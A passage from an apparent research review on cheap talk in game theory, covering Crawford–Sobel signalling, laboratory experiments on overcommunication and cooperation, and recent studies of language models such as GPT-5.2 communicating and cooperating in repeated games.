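Before the sender learns the state, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, so Sobel and Crawford expected players to settle on it. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, down to one with a single interval, in which the sender's message conveys no information.

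### Babbling when interests are identical

The uninformative equilibrium doesn't depend on a conflict of interest. Blume and colleagues explain this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. The sexton of Old North Church hangs no lantern, one or two to tell Paul Revere whether the British soldiers are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea. Suppose the three cases are equally likely, and each man gets a payoff of 8 if Revere does the right thing and nothing if he doesn't. If they share a code, they each get 8 every time.

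But if the sexton hangs his lanterns at random and Revere ignores them and guesses, the result is a babbling equilibrium. Each man averages only 2.67, yet neither can do better by changing only his own strategy. Such an equilibrium exists no matter how closely the players' preferences agree. Farrell proposed ruling out such cases by letting the sender say something new in plain language that only a truthful sender would want believed. This test works when interests are identical, but in Crawford–Sobel games it rejects every equilibrium whenever an informative one exists, so it cannot be used to predict how much the sender will convey there.

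People do get stuck this way at first if they have no common language. In a 1998 experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, six senders and six receivers with identical interests could use only the messages A and B, which had no clear meaning. They matched actions to states 48% of the time in the first round, no better than chance, but 95% of the time by the twentieth. Bruner and colleagues made the task harder by using three states and giving players no record of what other pairs had done. Players developed a complete code within 60 rounds in only three of the ten sessions.

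### Senders reveal more than they should

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission*, ran the first direct test of the model. Four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds with four possible states and four actions. A sender could name one state or any unbroken run of states. Actions matched states less often as preferences diverged, as the theory predicts. The exact equilibria did less well than this general prediction, with several fitting the data when preferences were close but none when preferences were further apart.

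A receiver who learns nothing in this game does equally well with action 2 or 3, so one who breaks the tie by following the message looks fully informed half the time. Cai and Wang removed this ambiguity in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), the working paper that became Cai and Wang (2006). Their states were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and receivers could choose any whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver wanted to match the state, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number above the state by a known bias. Senders could name a single state or a set of states from which the computer drew one at random. The subjects, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, met each partner at most once.

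The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those that Cai and Wang observed. A correlation of 1 means the two quantities move together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps predict the other.

| Bias | What the sender can reveal in equilibrium | State and message: predicted, observed | Message and action: predicted, observed | State and action: predicted, observed |
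|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the exact state | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1–3 or 5–9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 or 3–9 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | nothing | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

All three observed correlations fall as the bias rises. But except at the smallest bias, where senders can reveal everything anyway, their messages contained more information than the equilibrium allows, which experimenters call overcommunication. Receivers also relied on the messages more than they should have, and did worse for it at the largest bias. They averaged 65.8 points there, while a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could have expected 71.6. Senders gained about as much as receivers lost, so the average over both roles was close to the prediction (51.4 points against 50.5), even though players did not behave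 as predicted.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* summarises 25 years of such experiments in much the same way. Less information gets through as preferences diverge, but there is little or no sign of the intervals. Senders tend to add something to the true number instead.

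Evidence on whether overcommunication lasts is mixed. Cai and Wang saw no clear learning in up to 31 rounds. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders advised the same receiver, and their exaggeration increased over time until communication unravelled.

### Honesty or limited reasoning

One explanation is that people dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) added a cost for lying to the model and found that senders with low states reveal them, while those with high states still send the same message. Another explanation, called level-*k* reasoning, is that people think only a step or two ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A slightly more strategic sender expects to be believed and names the action she wants. A more strategic receiver subtracts the bias, and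 a sender who expects that exaggerates further.

Cai and Wang's data for the bias of 4 look like such a mixture. When the message was "5", the true state was 1 in 44% of cases, where senders named the action they wanted, and 5 in 29%, where they told the truth. The most common message overall was "9", which a sender two steps above simple honesty would send regardless of the state. About three-quarters of the subjects fitted one of the types in this scheme.

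In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) tried to separate the two explanations. Two subjects in the same role formed a team and exchanged opinions on how to play, which let the experimenters see what they expected of the other side. The subjects also reported private information to the experimenter in a task with no opponent, where only a preference for honesty could keep them from lying. Most truthful messages in the game were the best reply to what the senders believed about the receivers, and honesty in the solitary task predicted little about honesty in the game. Subjects also behaved no differently when they knew that the round would count towards the other player's pay, so concern for the other's earnings mattered little.

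This favours limited reasoning, at least in that game, and makes truthful messages harder to interpret. Lafky and colleagues cite an experiment by Sutter in which many senders tried to deceive the receiver by telling the truth, because they expected not to be believed.

### Private information in battle of the sexes

In the Crawford–Sobel model, one player has private information and the other acts, but in many coordination problems both players act and each knows something the other doesn't. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied a battle of the sexes game with this feature. Each player earned £1 if they met at that player's favourite place and nothing if they failed to meet. For meeting at the other place, a player earned 65 pence with probability 60% or 90 pence with probability 40%, and each player knew only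 their own amount. When these amounts differ, the pair earns most in total if the player who would lose 10 pence by giving way does so for the one who would lose 35.

The 144 participants, all students at York, played 20 rounds with changing partners. In one version, one player announced "0.65" or "0.90" before both chose where to go. In another, both announced at the same time, and in a third, neither player announced anything.

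When only one player speaks, a player whose second choice is worth 90 pence should claim that it is worth 65, so that the listener gives way. The standard prediction for selfish players is therefore that announcements cannot usefully guide actions. When both players speak, truth-telling can be an equilibrium. If their announcements differ, the player who reported 90 gives way. If the announcements are the same, the players use the mixed equilibrium and fail to coordinate about half the time. Falsely claiming 65 then increases the risk of failing to coordinate. With these payoffs, that risk is only just enough to deter lying, since a player whose second choice is worth 90 expects 72.9 pence from telling the truth and 72.7 from lying.

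Players told the truth 81% of the time with one speaker and 78% with two. Single speakers with 90 pence at stake reported it truthfully in 79% of cases, even though this worked against them, because listeners who believed them would take the better outcome. Speakers with 65 pence had no such reason to lie and were truthful in 82% of cases, so the chance to gain 10 pence by lying seems to have made hardly any difference.

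Listeners used the information. After an announcement of "0.65", pairs met at the speaker's favourite place 62% of the time and at the listener's 3%. After "0.90", they met at the listener's favourite 72% of the time and at the speaker's 4%. The benefit of one-way talk here came from more than letting the speaker choose, which had been its only source in the earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues.

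Pairs coordinated 69% of the time with one speaker, 63% with two and 52% without talk. Payoffs followed the same order, but the evidence that one speaker is better than two is modest. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the number of speakers did not matter, was 0.078 over all rounds and 0.037 in the second half. If everyone had told the truth and then played as Cabrales and colleagues expected, pairs would have coordinated every time with one speaker and about 73% of the time with two. The advantage of one speaker was in the direction the theory of lying costs predicts, but at 6 percentage points it was much smaller than the roughly 27 points the theory implies.

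### Can informative messages measure alignment?

In the Crawford–Sobel model, less information can get through as preferences diverge, so a designer can use informative messages to put an upper limit on the bias between the agents. Any informative message implies a bias below 1/4, and three distinct messages imply a bias below 1/12. Uninformative messages imply nothing about the bias, because even players with identical interests may babble.

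Informative messages from real players don't show that their preferences are closely aligned, even though they would in equilibrium. In Cai and Wang's game, messages were informative at a bias where equilibrium messages would carry no information. A correlation of about 0.75 between states and messages could come from perfectly strategic senders with a bias of 1.2 or from Los Angeles students with a bias of 2. An honesty norm also makes agents look more aligned than their payoffs are.

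The joint payoff is also an unreliable measure of what talk conveyed. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz in which sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers did not. Trade at the right price would have benefited both sides, but in theory the buyers' suspicion should have stopped it, with or without talk. When sellers could talk, more trades went through and total gains rose, mainly because gullible buyers believed inflated claims and bid too much. Someone looking only at total gains would have concluded that talk had helped the players share information.

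How much information talk conveys also depends on the channel, even when preferences stay fixed. Blume, Board and Kawamura, in *Noisy Talk*, showed that a little random error in transmission can make both sides better off at almost every level of bias. In their small example, two types of sender are equally likely. The first wants to be recognised, which would give both players 3, while the second wants to stay hidden. If messages always arrive, the second type imitates the first, and the receiver takes a safe action that gives both players 2. If the only message is instead a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time, the first type sends it and the second doesn't, because a missing pigeon no longer reveals his type. When the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows the sender is the first type, and both players' average payoff rises to 2.25.

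How much a message conveys also depends on who hears it. Farrell and Gibbons showed that a sender may be truthful when two receivers hear the same message, even if she would mislead each of them in private, and Battaglini and Makarov found this pattern in the laboratory. So if two AI agents' messages become more informative on a shared channel, the agents' preferences haven't necessarily become more aligned.

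Comparisons within one game are more reliable. Cai and Wang used the same rules and similar players at four levels of bias, and the levels came out in the expected order on every correlation. An experimenter who wants to judge a particular group's alignment could therefore first give its members the same task with payoffs that are identical for everyone. If their messages are uninformative even then, they probably lack a shared code or competence, and uninformative messages under the original payoffs would be weak evidence of conflict.

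## Why does talk raise cooperation even when interests conflict?

A player who cares only about money should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whatever anyone said beforehand. Yet people usually cooperate more when they can talk before such games. Either they already cared about more than money, or talking gave them a new reason to cooperate, and it is hard to tell which from a communication test.

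### How large is the effect?

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case of a social dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but all are better off if everyone cooperates. Another common social dilemma is the public goods game, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out, so the group gains from every contribution but the contributor loses.

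*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes and found that talk raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations (*d* = 1.01). If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who could talk would have cooperated more than about 84% of people who could not talk did. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (*d* = 1.21) than for written messages (*d* = 0.46).

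In *Institutions and Cooperation* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Jin, Spadaro and Balliet compared 2,340 estimates of cooperation from studies with 229,528 participants. They also analysed 909 effects from experiments that varied a feature of the game. Of the nine features, communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) raised cooperation most. In one model in the paper's supplement, communication was associated with a rise of about 0.53 in the log-odds of cooperation, which would raise a cooperation rate from 50% to 63%.

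The supplement reports that talk was associated with a larger rise in cooperation in studies where interests conflicted more, whereas the simple rule predicts a smaller one. It measures conflict with the K index, which divides what the players gain by all cooperating instead of all defecting by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. A low value means strong conflict, and Farrell and Rabin's joint-enterprise game scores (7 − 6)/(8 − 5), or 0.33. The evidence is weak, because the pattern was no longer statistically significant when Jin and colleagues included only games with real partners, or when they used a different measure of conflict in public goods games. But these data show no sign that talk stops working when interests conflict.

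Two other findings are hard to explain if talk only reduces uncertainty. Agranov points out that talk should then help less in larger groups, but Balliet found a stronger effect in larger groups. Agranov also reports that written messages have little or no effect in social dilemmas if players can only announce what they intend to do, as with Charness's slips of paper. Free-form chat works much better. Players can convey their plans equally well either way, but chat also lets them make promises in their own words, appeal to fairness and form an impression of each other.

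### Four reasons to cooperate

Researchers have proposed several motives that could make talk effective, and Farrell and Rabin's game shows how they differ. In that game, high effort costs a player 1 and brings the partner 2, whatever the partner does. So a player will choose high effort only if something other than money is worth more than 1 to them.

- **Promise-keeping.** The player dislikes breaking their word, as much as they would dislike losing an amount *c*. Having promised to work hard, they do so if *c* is above 1.
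- **Guilt aversion.** The player dislikes disappointing the partner. If the partner expects high effort with probability *q*, low effort leaves the partner 2*q* worse off than they expected. A player who feels guilt of *g* for each unit of disappointment works hard if 2*gq* is above 1.
- **Group identity.** The player sees the partner as one of their own group and counts each unit of the partner's payoff as worth *w* to themselves. They work hard if 2*w* is above 1.
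- **Conditional cooperation.** The player is willing to cooperate with a cooperator and dislikes exploiting one, by an amount *d*. If the partner works hard with probability *p*, the player does so too if *dp* is above 1.

Making a promise creates the cost *c*, and friendly contact may raise *w*, so in both cases talk changes what the player wants. With guilt, talk leaves the player's character the same but raises the partner's expectation *q*, which makes low effort less attractive. With conditional cooperation, talk raises only *p*, the player's own confidence in the partner.

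The last case is the one that fits the simple rule. Suppose both players are conditional cooperators with *d* = 2. Subtracting 2 from the payoff for exploiting a cooperator gives the game as they experience it:

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 6 |
| **Low effort** | 6, 5 | 6, 6 |

This is now a stag hunt, in which high effort by both players is an equilibrium and is the better choice for anyone who is more than 50% sure that the partner will also choose it. Although the money payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, such players fail to cooperate when they can't talk because they are uncertain what the partner will do.

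### Experiments that separate the motives

In 1994, Norbert Kerr and Cynthia Kaufman-Gilliland tested whether discussion raises cooperation through promises or group identity by varying how much a member's cooperation would help the group. This should matter to people who cooperate because they care about the group, but not to people who feel bound by a promise. Discussion still raised cooperation when a member's contribution could achieve little, which favours the promise explanation. In the terms used above, shrinking the benefit to others weakens the effect of *w* but leaves *c* unchanged.

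Promises and guilt are harder to separate, because a promise also raises the other person's expectations. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied both in 2006 with a trust game. As Agranov describes it, player A can take a safe outcome for both players or leave the decision to player B. B then chooses between "Roll", which gives A a good chance of a high payoff, and "Don't Roll", which is better for B. A may get a low payoff even if B rolls, so A cannot tell from a low payoff that B broke a promise.

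Free-form messages from B made A somewhat more willing to trust. Charness and Dufwenberg asked the A players how many B players they expected to roll, and asked the B players what they thought the A players had guessed. The B players who rolled tended to believe that A expected more of them, as guilt aversion predicts. But the same pattern would appear if these players simply kept their promises and knew those promises had raised A's hopes, or if they had already decided to roll and assumed others expected it of them.

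Christoph Vanberg's 2008 experiment separated the wish to keep one's word from the wish not to disappoint others. Pairs of people exchanged messages, and then some of those who had to decide got a new partner. The deciding players could see what someone else had told their new partners. The new partners did not know about the switch, so those who had received a promise still expected it to be kept. If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others, the deciding players should have treated these partners as well as the ones they had made promises to themselves. They treated them less well, even though they thought both expected about the same from them. The switch removed *c* and left *q* almost unchanged, and cooperation fell. People seem to care about keeping their own word, apart from what the other person expects.

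In 2010, Charness and Dufwenberg replaced the free-form message with a ready-made one, "I promise to choose Roll". Agranov reports that it did not make A more willing to trust. If any promise were binding, this one should have worked as well as any other, so A players apparently doubted a promise that B had not written.

Promise-keeping also explains only part of the rise in cooperation when people meet face to face. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tested three factors: reduced social distance, promises, and what they call type recognition, in which people judge how cooperative the other person is and act accordingly. Communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed roughly 74% of this, or about 41 points, to type recognition. The journal version also describes commitment as an important factor, but not the largest.

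Type recognition changes beliefs about a particular partner, and it can raise cooperation only among people who prefer to cooperate when their partner does. If type recognition is the reason talk affects cooperation, talk could also lower cooperation in some pairs, when one person seems untrustworthy. Vanberg's participants exchanged written messages and could not see each other. People may rely more on promises when they have little other information about their partner, so his result and that of He and colleagues can both be right.

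### Misreading a gain from talk

Suppose a manager runs a communication test on two partners in the joint enterprise and finds that their joint payoff rises from 12 to 14 when they can talk. The simple rule implies that they had been uncertain about each other. The manager decides that their meetings are an expensive way to remove uncertainty and replaces them with a screen that shows each partner how much work the other has already done.

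The screen may work even better than the meetings if the partners are conditional cooperators, but it will fail if they had cooperated because they had promised to. They have made no promises now, and a partner who sees that the other has worked hard still earns more from low effort. The manager has mistaken a conflict of interest that talk helped to overcome for a lack of information.

An experimenter can check for this error by truthfully telling one player what the other has already chosen, which removes the player's uncertainty about the partner's action. If players who know that their partner has cooperated still defect without talking first, but cooperate after a conversation, the conversation must have affected something other than their confidence in the partner. Having some pairs chat about an irrelevant subject instead can show whether contact alone has this effect.

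Experimenters can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a gain in cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma must come from promises or guilt. They will then overlook people who were willing to cooperate all along and only needed to hear that their partner was too. Experimenters cannot identify these people from the money payoffs.

### What belief questions can settle

A more direct check is to ask players what they expect. Each player states the probability that the partner will cooperate, once before any messages and again after the conversation. The experimenter can pay for accurate answers to give players a reason to take the question seriously.

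Comparing equally confident players can show whether talk raises cooperation only by changing what they expect their partner to do. Suppose that, among players who are 80% sure their partner will cooperate, 40% cooperate without talking and 70% cooperate after a conversation. Greater confidence can't explain the extra 30 points, because both groups are equally confident. If the two groups cooperate at the same rate, and talk only makes more players confident, changed beliefs are enough to explain the gain.

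Even then, the explanation is not certain. Players who become confident through talking may differ from players who were confident from the start. People may also infer their partner's intentions from their own, so deciding to cooperate may make them optimistic rather than the reverse. Someone who has decided to defect may report a low expectation of cooperation to justify the choice. Asking players about their partner before they choose may also make them think harder about the partner, which is a reason to run some sessions without the questions.

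To test for guilt, the experimenter also has to ask what each player thinks the partner expects, since guilt depends on *q* rather than *p*. Charness and Dufwenberg asked this, but they could not tell from the answers whether the expectation caused the cooperation. To find out, Vanberg had to design an experiment that separated the promise from the expectation. He then used belief questions to confirm that expectations had stayed about the same.

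### Repetition can make cooperation selfish

Everything so far has assumed that players meet once. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can pay even for someone who cares only about money, because a partner can punish defection later. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 30 points per round and mutual defection pays each 17. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 37, and the cooperator gets nothing. After each round, the game has an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasts five rounds on average.

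Suppose each player chooses between two plans for the whole game. One is always to defect. The other, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. Two grim-trigger players can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points each, and two defectors 5 × 17 = 85. If a defector plays a grim-trigger player, the defector can expect 105 points, from 37 in the first round and 17 in each of an average of four more, while the grim-trigger player can expect 68.

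| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 150, 150 | 68, 105 |
| **Always defect** | 105, 68 | 85, 85 |

Both players following grim trigger is an equilibrium, and so is both always defecting. If *p* is the chance that the partner follows grim trigger, a player expects 68 + 82*p* from following it too and 85 + 20*p* from always defecting. Grim trigger is better when *p* is above 17/62, or about 27%. Repetition has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem in which cooperating is fairly safe, so a little reassurance should be enough. Talk can then raise cooperation by helping players settle on the cooperative equilibrium, without changing their motives.

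When talk raises cooperation in a repeated dilemma, the players may be cooperating only because another round is likely. The increase is therefore weaker evidence of promise-keeping or guilt than the same increase in a one-shot game, and it is also weak evidence that the players' interests were aligned in each round. Agents that cooperate after talking during a long project may not do so in a single transaction.

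If talk mainly helps players settle on a plan, one conversation at the start may be enough. Balliet found no significant difference between talk before a repeated dilemma and talk during it. Dvorak and Fehrler did find a difference in their 2024 experiment, which Anwar and Georgalos used as a model for their own. People in the 2024 experiment cooperated with other people in 26% of rounds without talk, 79% after an initial chat and 90% when they could chat before every round. Random errors in the game sometimes made a cooperative choice look like a defection, which may have given players more misunderstandings to clear up.

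### People talking to an AI partner

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether talk still raises cooperation when the partner is a machine. They had 234 people in Lancaster and Birmingham play seven repeated games each. Most knowingly played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and the rest played against other people. The model started each game with no memory of the previous ones.

| Partner and channel | Rounds in which participants cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
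|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% | 69% |

One conversation produced almost all of the gain in cooperation. When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated somewhat more with the AI than with another person, but the difference in their own choices was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos did not include human pairs without chat, so they cannot say whether talk helps more with an AI partner or a human one. They also ran the silent games in Birmingham and the games with AI chat in Lancaster. They do not expect this to matter, because the student populations are similar, but the groups in the main comparison differ in location as well as in whether they could talk.

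When cooperation broke down in the silent games, the participant had defected first 99.6% of the time. The AI cooperated in the first round of 98–100% of these games, while participants did so in 58%.

The participants may have trusted the AI and still defected. By the calculation above, they needed only 27% confidence that their partner would cooperate and punish defection. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask what the participants expected, but they cite earlier one-shot experiments by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a person would, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. If the participants here were similar, many may have defected because they thought they could get away with it.

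The chat could have corrected that impression. GPT-5.2 stated a rule for playing the repeated game in 98% of the conversations before the first round, and threatened to punish defection in 95.5% of them. Without chat, it played most like tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Against such a partner, always cooperating earns an average of 150 points, while always defecting earns 105. Selfish participants who learned this from the chat would have had good reason to cooperate.

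Anwar and Georgalos conclude that talk with an AI works mainly by coordinating players on the cooperative equilibrium. Their results are consistent with that, but 39% of the participants' own messages before the first round contained a commitment, and some participants may have cooperated because they had promised to. Without data on beliefs, the results don't rule out this explanation.

Their evidence on promises also tells us little about whether people feel bound by a promise to a machine. They report that participants kept promises to cooperate in 94–98% of cases but carried out threats to punish in only 50%. These figures combine statements by people and by the AI, GPT-5.2, which made nearly all of them. When chat was available before every round, people wrote only about 10 of the 520 conditional promises and 14 of the 558 threats. The figures therefore mostly describe whether GPT-5.2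 did what it said.

Talk may also raise cooperation among language models for a reason that hardly applies to people in a laboratory. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model might obey a partner's "let's both choose A" as an instruction, whatever it believes about the partner. Talk would then raise cooperation without changing beliefs or goals. The experiment by Anwar and Georgalos can't show whether this happens, because GPT-5.2 already cooperated in the first round almost every time without messages.

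The restaurant game is a simple way to test whether an AI partner treats a message as evidence of the sender's plans or as an instruction. Suppose Susan writes, "I'm going to Eatery 1. You go to Eatery 2." A partner that wants to meet her and uses the message as evidence should go to Eatery 1, while one that follows the instruction will go to Eatery 2 and miss her.

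## Which message channels separate information from mere contact?

A telephone call between the two farmers can get the ditch cleared for reasons that have little to do with its content. The neighbour learns that the caller means to dig on Saturday, but he also hears a familiar voice, remembers that this man once lent him a ladder, and spends five minutes thinking about the ditch. A message to a language model can also change the model's output simply by adding to the text it processes before it acts, whatever the words mean.

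A communication test that compares talk with silence can't separate these effects. A placebo channel helps to separate them by giving the players contact or text without information relevant to the game. For example, the farmers might have the same five-minute call but talk only about football. If they then clear the ditch as often as after a call about digging, they didn't need to know each other's plans.

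### Talking about something else

The best-known placebo of this kind comes from Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma*. Groups of eight people faced a social dilemma with real money, and each person chose once. Some groups could not talk, some discussed an unrelated topic, and others discussed the dilemma itself. In some of the groups that discussed the dilemma, each member also declared what they would do. Discussing an unrelated topic let people get acquainted, but they still defected significantly more often than people who discussed the dilemma, as did people in the silent groups.

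In bargaining, contact alone may reduce breakdowns. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, the bargaining breaks down and both get nothing. Alvin Roth reported experiments in 1995 in which some pairs could talk face to face about anything before they bargained, while others could discuss only social matters and not the game. Offers rose and rejections fell even when the pairs made only small talk. This supports the uncontrolled social utility hypothesis, which holds that people who meet face to face bring in social motives that the experimenter did not create through payments and cannot control.

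*Unilateral Face-to-Face Communication in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Zultan, 2004) later repeated Roth's comparison by video and also let only one side communicate. The results suggest that strategic and emotional processes can each produce agreement, depending on who may communicate and about what. *The Uncontrolled Social Utility Hypothesis Revisited* draws the same conclusion and questions the earlier interpretation of Roth's experiments.

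The two games may differ because they require different amounts of goodwill. A responder in the ultimatum game earns more by accepting a slightly unfair offer than by rejecting it, so small talk only has to reduce his annoyance a little. A member of Dawes's groups had to give up money to cooperate. This is only a guess, since nobody ran both placebos in both games.

Greiner, Caravella and Roth (2014), in *Is avatar-to-avatar communication as effective as face-to-face communication?*, found that talking before an ultimatum game in the laboratory raised offers and agreement rates, and that talking face to face raised them more than text chat did. In the virtual world Second Life, where players appear as avatars, people cooperated more even without communication. A baseline without communication can therefore already include some of the social contact that an experimenter attributes to the channel.

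Even irrelevant conversation carries some information. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most of the gain from face-to-face talk came from people judging how cooperative their partner was, and they could presumably do some of that while talking about football. If small talk raises cooperation, people may have become fonder of each other or better at judging whom to trust. Belief questions before and after the conversation can help distinguish these explanations.

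### Writing a message that nobody receives

Another control separates the effect of writing a message from the effect of its being read. In the trust game in *Promises as commitments*, the player who had to decide whether to be trustworthy could first write a free-form message. Half of the messages, chosen at random, reached the other player, and an empty sheet replaced the rest.

Writers who had made a promise were more likely to be trustworthy than those who had not, even when the promise never arrived. The paper takes this as evidence that a promise commits its author regardless of its effect on the reader. Another explanation is that trustworthy people are more likely to write promises. This remains possible because only the delivery of messages was random, and writers chose whether to make a promise.

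The random part of the design gives firmer evidence. Writers were more trustworthy when their message arrived, whether or not they had promised anything. Reaching the other person seems to have mattered regardless of the content. In a comparison of free chat with silence, this effect would have looked like a result of what the players wrote.

### What a fixed set of messages leaves out

Experimenters can also restrict a channel by letting players announce only an action. Agranov notes in her survey that free-form messages are natural and rich but hard to analyse, while messages from a fixed list are easy to analyse but limit what players can express. A player who can only choose between boxes marked A and B can't explain the game to a confused partner or say "I'll do it as long as you do".

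In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (2002; journal version 2006), Bochet, Page and Putterman measured how much this matters in a public goods game. Students at Brown University played ten rounds in groups of four, each deciding in every round how much of 10 experimental dollars to put into a group account. Every dollar in the account paid 0.40 to each of the four members, so it returned 1.60 to the group but cost the contributor a net 0.60. Each player earned 16 per round if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed.

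Some groups could exchange only numbers. Before each round, members typed possible contributions, saw what the others had typed, and could change their entries as often as they liked until time ran out. Then the screen cleared and they made their real decisions. Other groups used an anonymous chat room, and others talked face to face for five minutes. The experimenters ruled out threats and side payments.

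| | No communication | Numbers only | Chat room | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When players could communicate | never | before every round | before rounds 1, 4 and 7 | before round 1 |
| Average contribution (out of 10) | 4.75 | 4.68 | 8.14 | 9.62 |
| Contribution in the last round | 1.94 | 1.95 | 5.21 | 7.81 |
| Average earnings per round | 12.85 | 12.89 | 14.88 | 15.77 |

Numerical messages had no detectable effect (p = 0.74), although the players who used them had the most opportunities to communicate. Chat had a large effect, but it wore off within a few rounds and returned after each new chat. Contributions in the chat groups fell from 9.33 in round 1 to 7.75 in round 3, rose to 9.42 after the second chat, fell to 6.92 in round 6, and rose to 9.00 after the third chat. By contrast, the groups that met in person kept contributing close to the maximum until near the end, after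 only a single conversation.

An experimenter would have concluded that talk is useless where interests conflict after offering only the number screen, but that it is useful there after offering only chat. Neither design could have shown which part of the chat was responsible for the effect, because Bochet and colleagues had no groups that chatted about something else.

One candidate is the wording of promises. Charness and Dufwenberg reported in *Broken Promises* (2008) that a ready-made promise in a trust game was much less effective than one in free text, even though both committed the sender to the same action. The difference must come from something else about the free-text message, such as an explanation, a friendly tone, or the effort of writing it.

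Another candidate is attitude, which Wang and Houser (2019) define in *Demanding or deferring?* as how strongly the sender wants the message to be followed. Susan might write "Eatery 1, I've already booked" or "Eatery 1, but I really don't mind". If Roberto names Eatery 2 at the same moment, their announcements conflict, but they may be able to tell from the attitudes who should give way. Wang and Houser found that people expressed attitudes in free-form messages, responded to them, and coordinated significantly better as a result.

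According to Agranov, players coordinated as well with a restricted two-dimensional message as with free text, while a one-dimensional message was less effective. An experimenter can therefore find out what free text contributes, without giving up control, by adding the parts of a conversation back one at a time until players coordinate as well as they do with free text.

How much restricted messages leave out depends on the game. In a two-player stag hunt, bare announcements are usually enough. Agranov reports that Hu and colleagues studied a battle of the sexes in which each player's gains from each outcome were private information. They found free-form messages far more effective than restricted ones, raising the coordination rate to 85% and almost doubling the players' payoffs.

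Theory can also provide a benchmark. *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* studies a game in which the group benefits only if enough members contribute, and each member knows only their own cost of contributing. It compares yes-or-no messages, messages from a longer list of numbers, and unrestricted chat, and derives a limit on how much each could improve efficiency. If players exceed the limit for a channel, they must be gaining something from it beyond the exchange of information that the theory allows for.

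### Stating an intention or making a request

Even when messages are restricted, a small change in wording alters what people are willing to say. Wang and Flannery (2021), in *Intention or Request*, had pairs exchange messages in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma, and a game similar to battle of the sexes. Some players could state which action they intended to take, while others could ask their partner to take an action.

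In the first two games, the wording made little difference, since a player who means to hunt stag also wants the partner to. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who could make requests sent more cooperative messages than those who stated intentions, but also departed from them more often. Wang and Flannery suspect that an aversion to lying explains this. A defector who says "I'll cooperate" has lied, but he can say "please cooperate" without lying because he would benefit if his partner did.

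A request channel can serve as a control for the discomfort of lying. If requests help as much as statements of intent, that discomfort is probably not what holds players to their agreement. It would be a mistake to include requests when measuring how often players kept their word, because a request doesn't commit the sender to an action.

### Four small language models

Lorè and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, and the only one here with language models. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Pairs of agents built on the same model played the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt or Harmony for ten rounds, without being told how many rounds to expect. The instructions presented each game in one of six ways: as a neutral interaction or as a matter of business, environmental policy, friendship, teamwork or international relations. They ran 100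 pairs for each combination of model, game and framing, both with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

Agents switched their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and increased it in five, all five of which were presented as friendship or teamwork. The remaining 20 showed no clear effect. The table gives the percentage of switches without and with messages.

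| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85 → 13 | 100 → 13 | 93 → 10 | 100 → 9 |
| Granite | 95 → 24 | 99 → 19 | 81 → 15 | 93 → 16 |
| Gemma | 44 → 22 | 54 → 26 | 17 → 12 | 13 → 11 |
| Falcon | 52 → 36 | 43 → 30 | 25 → 25 | 28 → 24 |

The steadier play was mostly cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents chose A, the cooperative action, in 72% of rounds with messages and 42% of rounds without. Average payoffs were higher with messages in all four games, by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round.

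### A gain where there was nothing to coordinate

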